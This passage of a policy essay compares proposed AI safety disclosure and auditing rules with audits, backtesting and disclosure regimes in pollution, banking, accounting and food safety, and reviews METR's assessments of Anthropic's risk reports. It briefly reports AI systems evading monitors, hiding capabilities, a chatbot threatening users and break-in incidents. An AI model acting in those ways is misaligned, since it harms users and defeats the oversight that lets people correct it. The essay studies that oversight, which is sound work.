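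Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement probably didn't come from better auditors joining the new system. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

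A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. It did use them, cutting off water or electricity at least once at about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might do much less where the regulator rarely acts on them.

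Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business.

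An AI regulator could copy the back-checks by paying a second team to rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests. But AI models are harder to check than smoke, because the engineers in Gujarat had standard instruments and a legal limit to compare the readings with. Rerunning Heron's virology test would show whether the 41% figure was accurate, but wouldn't establish that this level was safe.

### Comparing a bank's model with its losses

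Bank supervisors can check one kind of model for adequacy without having to agree with the bank about how to build it. Each day, the model gives a figure that the bank's trading losses should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor then counts how often the losses did exceed it, which is called backtesting. Over 250 trading days, about a year, losses should exceed a correct figure about

0.01 × 250 = 2.5 times.

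The count will vary by chance. Under the Basel Committee's backtesting rules, which date from 1996, up to four exceedances raise no concern. Five or more lead to scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement, and at ten the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. If the days are independent, the chance of reaching five depends on the quality of the model as follows:

| True share of days on which losses exceed the figure | Expected number in 250 days | Chance of five or more |
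|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 2.5 | 11% |
| 2% | 5 | 56% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87% |

A bank with an accurate model will therefore face scrutiny about one year in nine, while a bank whose losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should will escape it 44% of the time. One year's results are a fairly weak test, but the evidence accumulates, and the bank can't influence it by describing its model more persuasively. Researchers used a similar comparison to show that German banks' approved models underpredicted defaults.

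Backtesting works for trading models because there is a new result to check every trading day. A model of the worst annual loss in a hundred years gets only one result a year, so it would take about 250 years to match one year of trading results. Catastrophic AI risk is even harder to check this way, since 30 model-years without a catastrophe can't rule out an annual risk of 9%.

### Forecasts that can fail sooner

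A developer could instead make forecasts about more frequent events that matter to its safety argument. Before releasing Heron's successor, it might predict:

- what share of simulated break-ins its monitors will catch;
- how many hours outside red-teamers will need to get past the safeguards;
- how much the virology score will rise with ten times as many tokens;
- how many test machines a surprise inspection will find with unapproved internet access.

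An auditor could compare these forecasts with the results within weeks. If the developer gave a 90% range for each of 100 independent quantities, about ten results should fall outside their ranges. Sixteen or more would do so by chance only about 4% of the time, so an auditor could reasonably ask a developer with 25 misses to explain them.

Someone other than the developer should choose the questions, because otherwise the developer could forecast things it already knows. The scoring also has to penalise very wide ranges, since a forecast that the monitors will catch between 0% and 100% of break-ins can't be wrong. Even a developer with an excellent record might be mistaken about whether a model that got past its monitors could cause a catastrophe, because no frequent event tests that part of the argument. A poor record would be more informative, as it would show that the developer doesn't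 understand its own safeguards well enough to support a confident estimate of the risk.

### Companies that report on their own controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires managers of American public companies to assess and report on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. One such control might prevent an employee from both approving a payment and recording it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. A company must disclose a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would let a material error into the accounts.

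*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. The weaknesses therefore existed when the companies originally reported on their controls, but only about a third had disclosed any at the time, and that share fell over the study period. Companies were less likely to disclose weaknesses if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to disclose them if the auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditors.

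The two-thirds figure can't be applied to all weaknesses, because the sample leaves out companies that found and fixed a weakness before it caused an error and so never had to restate their accounts. Some managers may also have been unaware of the problem. But these companies had settled accounting rules and an established auditing profession, which AI developers lack.

In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that penalties were more likely for companies that had failed to report weaknesses in their internal controls. After a restatement, lawsuits and changes of management were more common at companies that had reported them. A regulator that wants AI developers to admit weaknesses in their testing would need to make the consequences of staying silent worse than those of disclosing.

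### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest thing to an adequacy check in frontier AI is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One of these concerned misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. It based this on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

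In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is much less reassuring than a finding that the risk is low, because capabilities keep improving.

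The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

METR had more access for two documents it published in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

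The public and private reports also differed in how they described the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems fair, because the public wording would also fit a speed-up of 1.3.

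METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore had an assessment from outside Anthropic, but they had to trust METR about the evidence they couldn't see.

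A review can also lead a developer to correct its argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR's updated review anticipated changes to the report. Preparing for a review can uncover incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.

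### What employees may tell an evaluator

An evaluator who has only documents may not know what is missing from them. Employees can fill in those gaps, for example by pointing out that a test kept crashing or that nobody trusted the grader. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials and written answers and let METR interview key employees. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) read five passages that the public couldn't see, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

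Contact with METR became part of a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI. The Associated Press reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

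The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Deciding between these accounts would require seeing the messages and the policies. A company can have good reasons to control what employees send even to a trusted evaluator, such as protecting customers' data or details of its training methods. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other employees will probably say less if they don't know which conversations are allowed. California's SB 53 would give them limited comfort, because it protects certain whistleblower reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people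 with responsibility inside the company, but not reports to a private evaluator.

Written permission agreed in advance would remove much of the doubt. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to Syzov (2026, in Ukrainian). A regulator could require every developer to adopt a similar rule and list the exceptions.

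### Pay, access and scarcity

The plants in Gujarat had power over their auditors because they paid them. An AI developer can have similar power over an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it controls access and an evaluator that offends it might not be invited back. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

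Anthropic has since offered better terms than it did for the November assessment, when it had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Syzov reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its right to veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may publicly say whether it considers a redaction justified.

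SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR.

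METR's published criticism of Anthropic somewhat weakens the worry about independence, since an evaluator that only wanted to please the company wouldn't have called its report "far from adequate". Still, nobody knows what an evaluator without ties to Anthropic would have written. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its inspectors because it dislikes their findings. Legal powers would give the same protection to a government inspector, or to a private evaluator acting on the government's behalf.

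A shortage of evaluators would be harder to fix by law. The experiment in Gujarat used 42 audit firms in its first year, and they offered to audit more plants than the researchers had to assign. Far fewer organisations can judge whether a test of a frontier model was adequate. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. If a regulator excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues at a developer, hardly anyone who understood the tests might be left.

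Illinois's annual audits will increase demand for auditors, and the state lets each developer choose its own, as Gujarat did under its old system. Illinois could instead collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay for back-checks. It should also look at the price, because an audit priced below the cost of the required work probably left some of it out. If only three or four firms are qualified, assigning them would still stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor, but the state might struggle to find a separate team for the back-checks.

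Repeatable tests would ease the shortage of experts a little. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers such tests important, along with access and expertise. A competent engineer can rerun a well-documented test without being able to design one, so a regulator could have less specialised staff repeat the tests and save the few experts for judging whether the tests are adequate.

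## Risk reduction: whether harm fell

An accurate, well-audited disclosure can still fail to prevent any harm. To judge whether a rule reduced harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually use difference-in-differences, taking the change in harm in a place that adopted the rule and subtracting the change over the same period in a similar place that didn't.

In January 1998, for example, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display to customers. Hospital admissions for food-related illness changed between 1997 and 1998 as follows:

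- Los Angeles County: down 13.3%;
- the rest of California: up 3.2%.

The estimated effect of the grades is −13.3 − 3.2 = −16.5 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole state equally, such as a change in how hospitals record illness. But one large cause affected Los Angeles more than the rest of the state, and the subtraction doesn't remove its effect.

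### Restaurant grades and contaminated eggs

In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie published a fuller analysis covering 1995 to 1999, which also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness with admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers. They concluded that grades had reduced food-related admissions by about 20%. The finding became a standard example of disclosure that works, and nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

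Ho and colleagues had hoped to build on the result in designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. They planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome, but admissions varied too much for the trial to detect even a 20% fall reliably. They then collected admissions from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964 to find out why Los Angeles looked so different.

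The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before the grades. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination of hens and HACCP plans, and illness fell across Southern California for the rest of the decade. The north had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no such fall. Neighbouring Orange County, which has never graded its restaurants in modern times, makes a better comparison:

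| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of grading, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County.

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which checks whether a method finds an effect in a place where the policy did not change. They repeated the original analysis on the Southern California counties outside Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated fall in admissions was 24% to 27%, the same range they found when they repeated the analysis for Los Angeles.

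In a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with northern and central California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have benefited neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave good reasons to doubt that it did. The apparent drop in illness occurred across Southern California within the first three months of 1998. Los Angeles alone had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so most couldn't have had a grade by then. The decline had also begun in 1994. Adding just two earlier years of data showed that illness trends in Los Angeles and Northern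 California already differed before grading began.

The eggs are a much better explanation than the spillover, so the best-known evidence for publishing a simple safety score can't support the claim that people based on it. California Healthline's *Hospitalizations From Food-Borne Illnesses Decline in Los Angeles County* later reported that admissions there fell from 382 in 1997 to 280 in 2000, but that decline can't support the claim either, because illness was falling in ungraded counties too. The grades may still have had an effect, since the corrected methods, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, are too weak to detect even a substantial one.

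Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable but has similar weaknesses. Researchers in Minnesota compared salmonella infections in New York City with those in the rest of New York State and credited the city's restaurant grades with a reduction, according to *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018). A survey of American food safety agencies, described in Food Safety Magazine, found that those using some form of grading reported 61% fewer outbreaks on average than those that didn't. But each agency had chosen its own system, and the agencies that grade may differ from the others in size, staffing or how hard they look for outbreaks.

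Grades can also drift. In New York, 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before, which may mean that kitchens became cleaner or that inspectors became more generous. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious failings. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the problem was grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistency between inspectors in New York. The project also notes some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time. If 99 of every 100 restaurants display an A, a diner learns almost nothing from the card. These problems arose even though the restaurants, unlike Heron's developer, did not grade themselves.

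### Annual reports on drinking water

The evidence for publishing results is stronger for drinking water. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers that serve people all year have had to report annually on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with up to 500 customers need only provide the report on request. Those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for instance in a newspaper, and those with 10,000 or more must mail it to customers. Those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

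These cut-offs help researchers because suppliers of similar size on either side should be alike in most other ways. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail their reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by more, 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

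Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 suppliers nationwide. They paired suppliers above each cut-off with similar ones below it. After the reports began, suppliers with more than 500 customers had 0.023 fewer health-related violations a year on average, while the smaller ones paired with them had about 0.016 more. The difference is

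−0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039,

or about 31% of the larger suppliers' earlier average of 0.127. With further statistical controls, Baker and colleagues put the reduction at around 33%. It lasted for at least four years, which is as long as they could follow it before new water standards complicated the comparison.

In the national study, most of the benefit came from having to publish a report at all. The evidence that mailing the report or posting it online added anything was less robust, although mailing had seemed to matter in Massachusetts.

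Customer anger is also unlikely to explain the effect. Households can rarely choose another water supplier, and the effect was no stronger in richer areas or in areas with different politics. Many customers may not have understood the reports. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities’ consumer confidence reports* describes a review of 268 reports that found they communicated risk poorly. Baker and colleagues think the rule most likely worked because preparing the report led suppliers to learn from their violations and improve their processes, though they had no data on those processes to test this.

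Fewer violations don't necessarily mean less illness, however, and suppliers take their own samples. They could game the figures by adding more disinfectant, which kills germs but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no rise in violations involving these by-products. They couldn't check whether suppliers had timed or placed their samples to avoid detecting a violation, a practice that earlier research had found in Massachusetts. Federal auditors have estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the EPA. Missing reports alone wouldn't create a false effect, but they would if suppliers that had to publish also became better at keeping violations out of the records.

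### Pollution plans

Planning rules seem to have reduced pollution as well. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws for toxic chemicals, which 14 states had adopted. The total pounds of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants that were required to plan. These plants were also more likely to take up source reduction, which means changing a product or process so that it creates less waste.

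The plants reported these releases themselves, and some of the apparent decline may have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold. But the finding on source reduction suggests that some of the decline was real. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues studied 334,000 source reduction projects, comparing each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, then with the same chemical at other plants. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the year the plant carried it out. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. A plan full of inventory improvements might therefore satisfy an official without reducing releases.

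Bui (2011), in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader set of state programmes, which offered plants technical advice and grants or charged them filing fees and penalties. Average releases were 39% lower after a state adopted its programme. After allowing for other changes over the period, Bui attributed a fall of about 12% to the programmes. The reduction was 24% in states that acted early and 5% in those that acted late, possibly because plants in the late states had already learned from the early ones.

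Technical advice and education helped most. Penalties for failing to report mostly made no difference, though reported releases did fall for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees tended to go with higher reported releases, which Bui thinks may reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution. Both results make it hard to judge a disclosure rule by the figures it produces. If regulators can't verify releases, a rise in the reported total might mean that reporting has improved.

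Bui also credits the federal Pollution Prevention Act with reducing releases by 65% to 76%. That figure deserves much less weight because the Act applied nationwide from 1990, leaving no obvious group of unaffected plants for comparison.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies adopted their own planning programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. Public opinion of the industry was poor, and people tended not to distinguish between chemical companies. The main trade association therefore made participation a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects from accident prevention to dealings with the local community. It set no pollution targets for companies to meet.

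Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied the programme (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

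King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data from 3,606 plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. They found no evidence that membership helped companies improve faster. The plants reported their own releases here too, but members and non-members used the same federal system, so errors in it shouldn't have hidden a large benefit.

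A careless company could join for the reputation and leave the work to others. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has less reason to make it succeed. The programme could still have reduced the risk of accidents, which King and Lenox didn't measure because accidents are too rare. That is a serious gap for chemical plants, and rare accidents would be the main concern with frontier AI developers.

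The American nuclear industry had a similar but more powerful body, which twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced its programme's old codes with a modernised management system and added mandatory security rules with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of compliance.

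### Fewer illnesses from juice

The juice rule had government inspectors, which Responsible Care lacked, and a numeric standard for treatment. When announcing the rule, FDA (2001) estimated that juice made 16,000 to 48,000 people ill each year and that the rule would prevent at least 6,000 of those illnesses. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, applied difference-in-differences to 1998–2008 data and found 462 to 508 fewer illnesses a year. They still judged that the benefits compared favourably with the cost.

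The reduction in illnesses that Minor and Parrett found was about 8% of what FDA had promised, but the two figures probably don't count the same illnesses. Minor and Parrett used federal records of foodborne illnesses and outbreaks. A case usually has to reach a doctor or health department, and then someone has to trace it to juice, before it is recorded as a juice illness. Most people with an upset stomach stay at home and never learn what caused it. FDA's estimate must include many such unreported cases, because the three outbreaks it named in its announcement had made only 581 people ill between 1996 and 2000.

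If only one in 12 or 13 juice illnesses was recorded, Minor and Parrett's figure would match FDA's forecast almost exactly. Nobody has established the actual share, so the forecast might have been about right or far too optimistic.

The estimate is also oddly large for outbreak records. The rule would have to prevent more illnesses every year than the 423 caused by the largest of FDA's three outbreaks. Difference-in-differences can produce such a result if illness rose in the comparison group while juice illness stayed low. A few large outbreaks can also shift the averages greatly, as they did in California.

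The same researchers' work on eggs is another reason for caution. Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, used the same years of data and the same general method, and credited a federal egg rule with preventing 308 to 434 salmonella illnesses a year when it was only a proposal and bound no one. Producers may have acted early because they expected the rule, but eggs may also have become safer for some other reason, and the data would look the same in both cases.

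Planning also can't control a hazard if no step in the process removes it. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, published by the Mercatus Center, a think tank sceptical of regulation, argues that HACCP failed for raw oysters because nobody cooks them. It says illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011 despite the rule. That figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the rule was useless, but the point about the missing step is sound. A juice maker, by contrast, can include pasteurisation in its plan and know that it will kill the germs. If Heron's developer identified a danger but had no reliable safeguard against it, a more detailed plan would record the problem without solving it, unless the plan also ruled out releasing the model.

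### Separating disclosure from inspection and limits

The water reports come closest to isolating the effect of disclosure. Suppliers on both sides of each cut-off already had to meet legal limits on contaminants, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of what the larger ones had to publish. But it can't show what publication would achieve without the limits. Managers who reported a violation knew they had exceeded a level the law already defined as unsafe. Heron's developer can't judge a 97% refusal rate in the same way until someone decides what rate is acceptable.

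Bennear's results are the best evidence that a duty to plan can work without a numeric limit on the outcome. But many of the plants also reported to the public Toxics Release Inventory and could get free technical advice. Planning may have worked partly because managers knew the public would see the results.

Members of Responsible Care also had plans and public release figures, but did no better than other companies. The obvious difference is that state law required the planning, while the trade association's codes had no outside checks or penalties. The comparison is only suggestive, because the companies that joined were dirtier to begin with and the two studies used different methods.

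The experiment in Gujarat provides better evidence on checking, because more honest audits, backed by real penalties, reduced pollution without any change in the legal limits. The effects of the juice rule's plans, inspections and numeric standard can't be separated, because all three took effect together.

Numeric limits can do far more than any of these disclosure rules when the regulator knows what to limit. Gray and Shadbegian studied a 1998 federal rule for pulp and paper mills, using data on about 150 mills. Chloroform releases fell by nearly 99%, almost exactly as the EPA had predicted. Reductions in the other toxic air pollutants the rule was meant to control were smaller than predicted and not always statistically significant.

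Researchers will find it much harder to measure the effect of AI disclosure laws. Baker and colleagues had tens of thousands of water suppliers and several cut-offs. California's $500 million revenue threshold is a similar cut-off, but too few frontier developers fall on either side of it for a useful comparison. Waiting for New York and Illinois to start enforcing their laws won't help much, because the same companies sell their models in all three states. Researchers will mostly have to compare the same developers before and after a law takes effect. In Bui's pollution data, such a comparison made the state programmes look about three times as effective as they were.

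## The argument for methods over metrics, premise by premise

People who want regulators to ask developers how they test, and not just for scores and incident counts, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The gravest harms from AI haven't happened yet, so nobody can count them.
2. A test result means little without its method.
3. Methods are harder to game than numbers.
4. Outsiders can check methods.
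5. Developers test better if they have to disclose how they test.

Therefore, regulators should require disclosure of methods rather than outcome metrics.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the five premises, even if all of them are true. If a score means little without its method, regulators have a reason to ask for both. The argument for leaving the score out needs a further premise, such as that officials who have a score stop reading the description of the method.

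### Harms that nobody can count yet

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost on its tenth launch in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The nine successes were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even with a 28% risk of disaster on each launch, the shuttle would have survived nine in a row about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The paper argues that evidence about AI is similarly biased towards harms that have happened before and are easy to measure.

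Critics reply that a law about harms nobody has seen rests on speculation. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said that rules should be based on empirical evidence. But much of that evidence is inside the companies, so a high standard of evidence for new rules can prevent anyone from collecting it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on it, so outside researchers couldn't learn which decisions had caused it. A duty to disclose is also a much smaller burden than a ban, so justifying it should take less evidence.

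A better objection is that regulators can already count relevant incidents, since the break-ins of 2026 were serious but not catastrophic. They could learn a lot from such cases, but only if the law included them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the EU wrote its definition of a serious incident before it added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition requires actual harm, so a grave near miss might not count, and harm to property is the only kind that might plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

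Unprecedented harms are also a problem for tests. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare red-teaming to the stress tests banks underwent before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Both kinds of test mostly cover scenarios somebody has already imagined. A developer can therefore describe its tests fully and honestly even when those tests miss the danger that matters most.

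Still, a description of the test gives outsiders a chance to notice what the test left out. If a bank had disclosed that it tested nothing worse than a 10% fall in house prices, a reader could have asked about a 30% fall. A passing result alone wouldn't have revealed that limit.

### What a score means without its method

This premise has the most direct support. The same model can give a dangerous answer in 5% of single attempts and at least one dangerous answer in 92% of sets of 50 attempts, and a developer can add several points to a score by reporting the best of many runs. A test also may not measure what its name suggests. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured general capability, so a rising safety score may only mean that the model has become more capable.

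The regulator could instead fix the method, so that every developer's score means the same thing. A Chinese standard for generative AI comes close to this. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, report that it requires developers to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. But developers put together their own question banks, so two models that both score 95% may have been tested on very different questions.

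If the regulator also wrote the questions and ran the test, it would already know the method, and the developer would have little left to describe. A score would still mean little without its method, but this premise supports requiring developers to disclose their methods only where regulators have no adequate test of their own.

That is currently the case for most of the most serious risks. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) describes red-teaming as largely ad hoc and constantly changing as models change. AI developers lack the kind of established science that drug companies use to decide which risks to look for and how to analyse a trial. Hadfield thinks this is why governments haven't specified how to conduct red-teaming or what result would be acceptable.

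### Whether methods are harder to game

A company can game a metric without saying anything false, but to game a full description of its testing methods, it has to omit something, write vaguely or lie. This makes gaming harder only if someone is likely to notice.

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 newspaper article, the economist Roland Fryer doubts that regulators understand the industry well enough. They often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company, knowing this, acts strategically. On this view, disclosure laws produce a lot of paperwork but reveal nothing that a company wants to hide.

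Fryer also thinks that AI laws can do more harm than they prevent. He works with companies that stopped using hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms had been better at choosing on merit than people alone. That example has limited bearing on disclosure, since a company can describe its tests without becoming liable for every bad hire. It becomes more relevant if prosecutors use the descriptions as evidence.

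Fryer's point about information is harder to answer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the mechanisms for ensuring its accuracy, and finds the same gap in American nutrition labels. The remedy is to raise the chance of catching a false or empty disclosure. A developer could, for example, save $195,000 by recycling an old risk analysis. If inspections raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter this would fall from $1.95 million to $390,000, well below California's cap of $1 million.

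Inspection doesn't always work, since German banks gamed risk models that supervisors had approved. But understating risk let those banks hold less capital. A developer has less to gain from misdescribing its tests if no particular score decides whether it can release the model.

### Whether outsiders can check them

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can sometimes judge a developer's safety argument, and the experiment in Gujarat showed that back-checks can make auditors more honest. Both depended on access. Hadfield notes that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but few could afford to build a frontier model to study. If they test a developer's model through its public interface, they may not be able to tell which filters affected the answers or whether the developer has since changed the model.

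AI regulators also lack staff. Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even a well-established regulator can struggle to make companies finish their tests. When the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

AI regulators would need fewer examiners than bank regulators do, because there are thousands of banks and only a handful of frontier developers. If a regulator assigned 25 specialists to each of eight developers, it would need 200 people. A national government could easily pay them, but it would have much more trouble finding enough people who understand the tests and don't depend on the developers.

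The premise is therefore true of compliance, if the auditor can see the logs, and only partly true of adequacy.

### Whether disclosure leads to better testing

When American water suppliers had to publish their violations, the number fell by about a third, probably because preparing the reports made managers look for the causes. Hadfield expects a similar effect on developers, who would need to keep better internal records of what they had built and what they knew about it.

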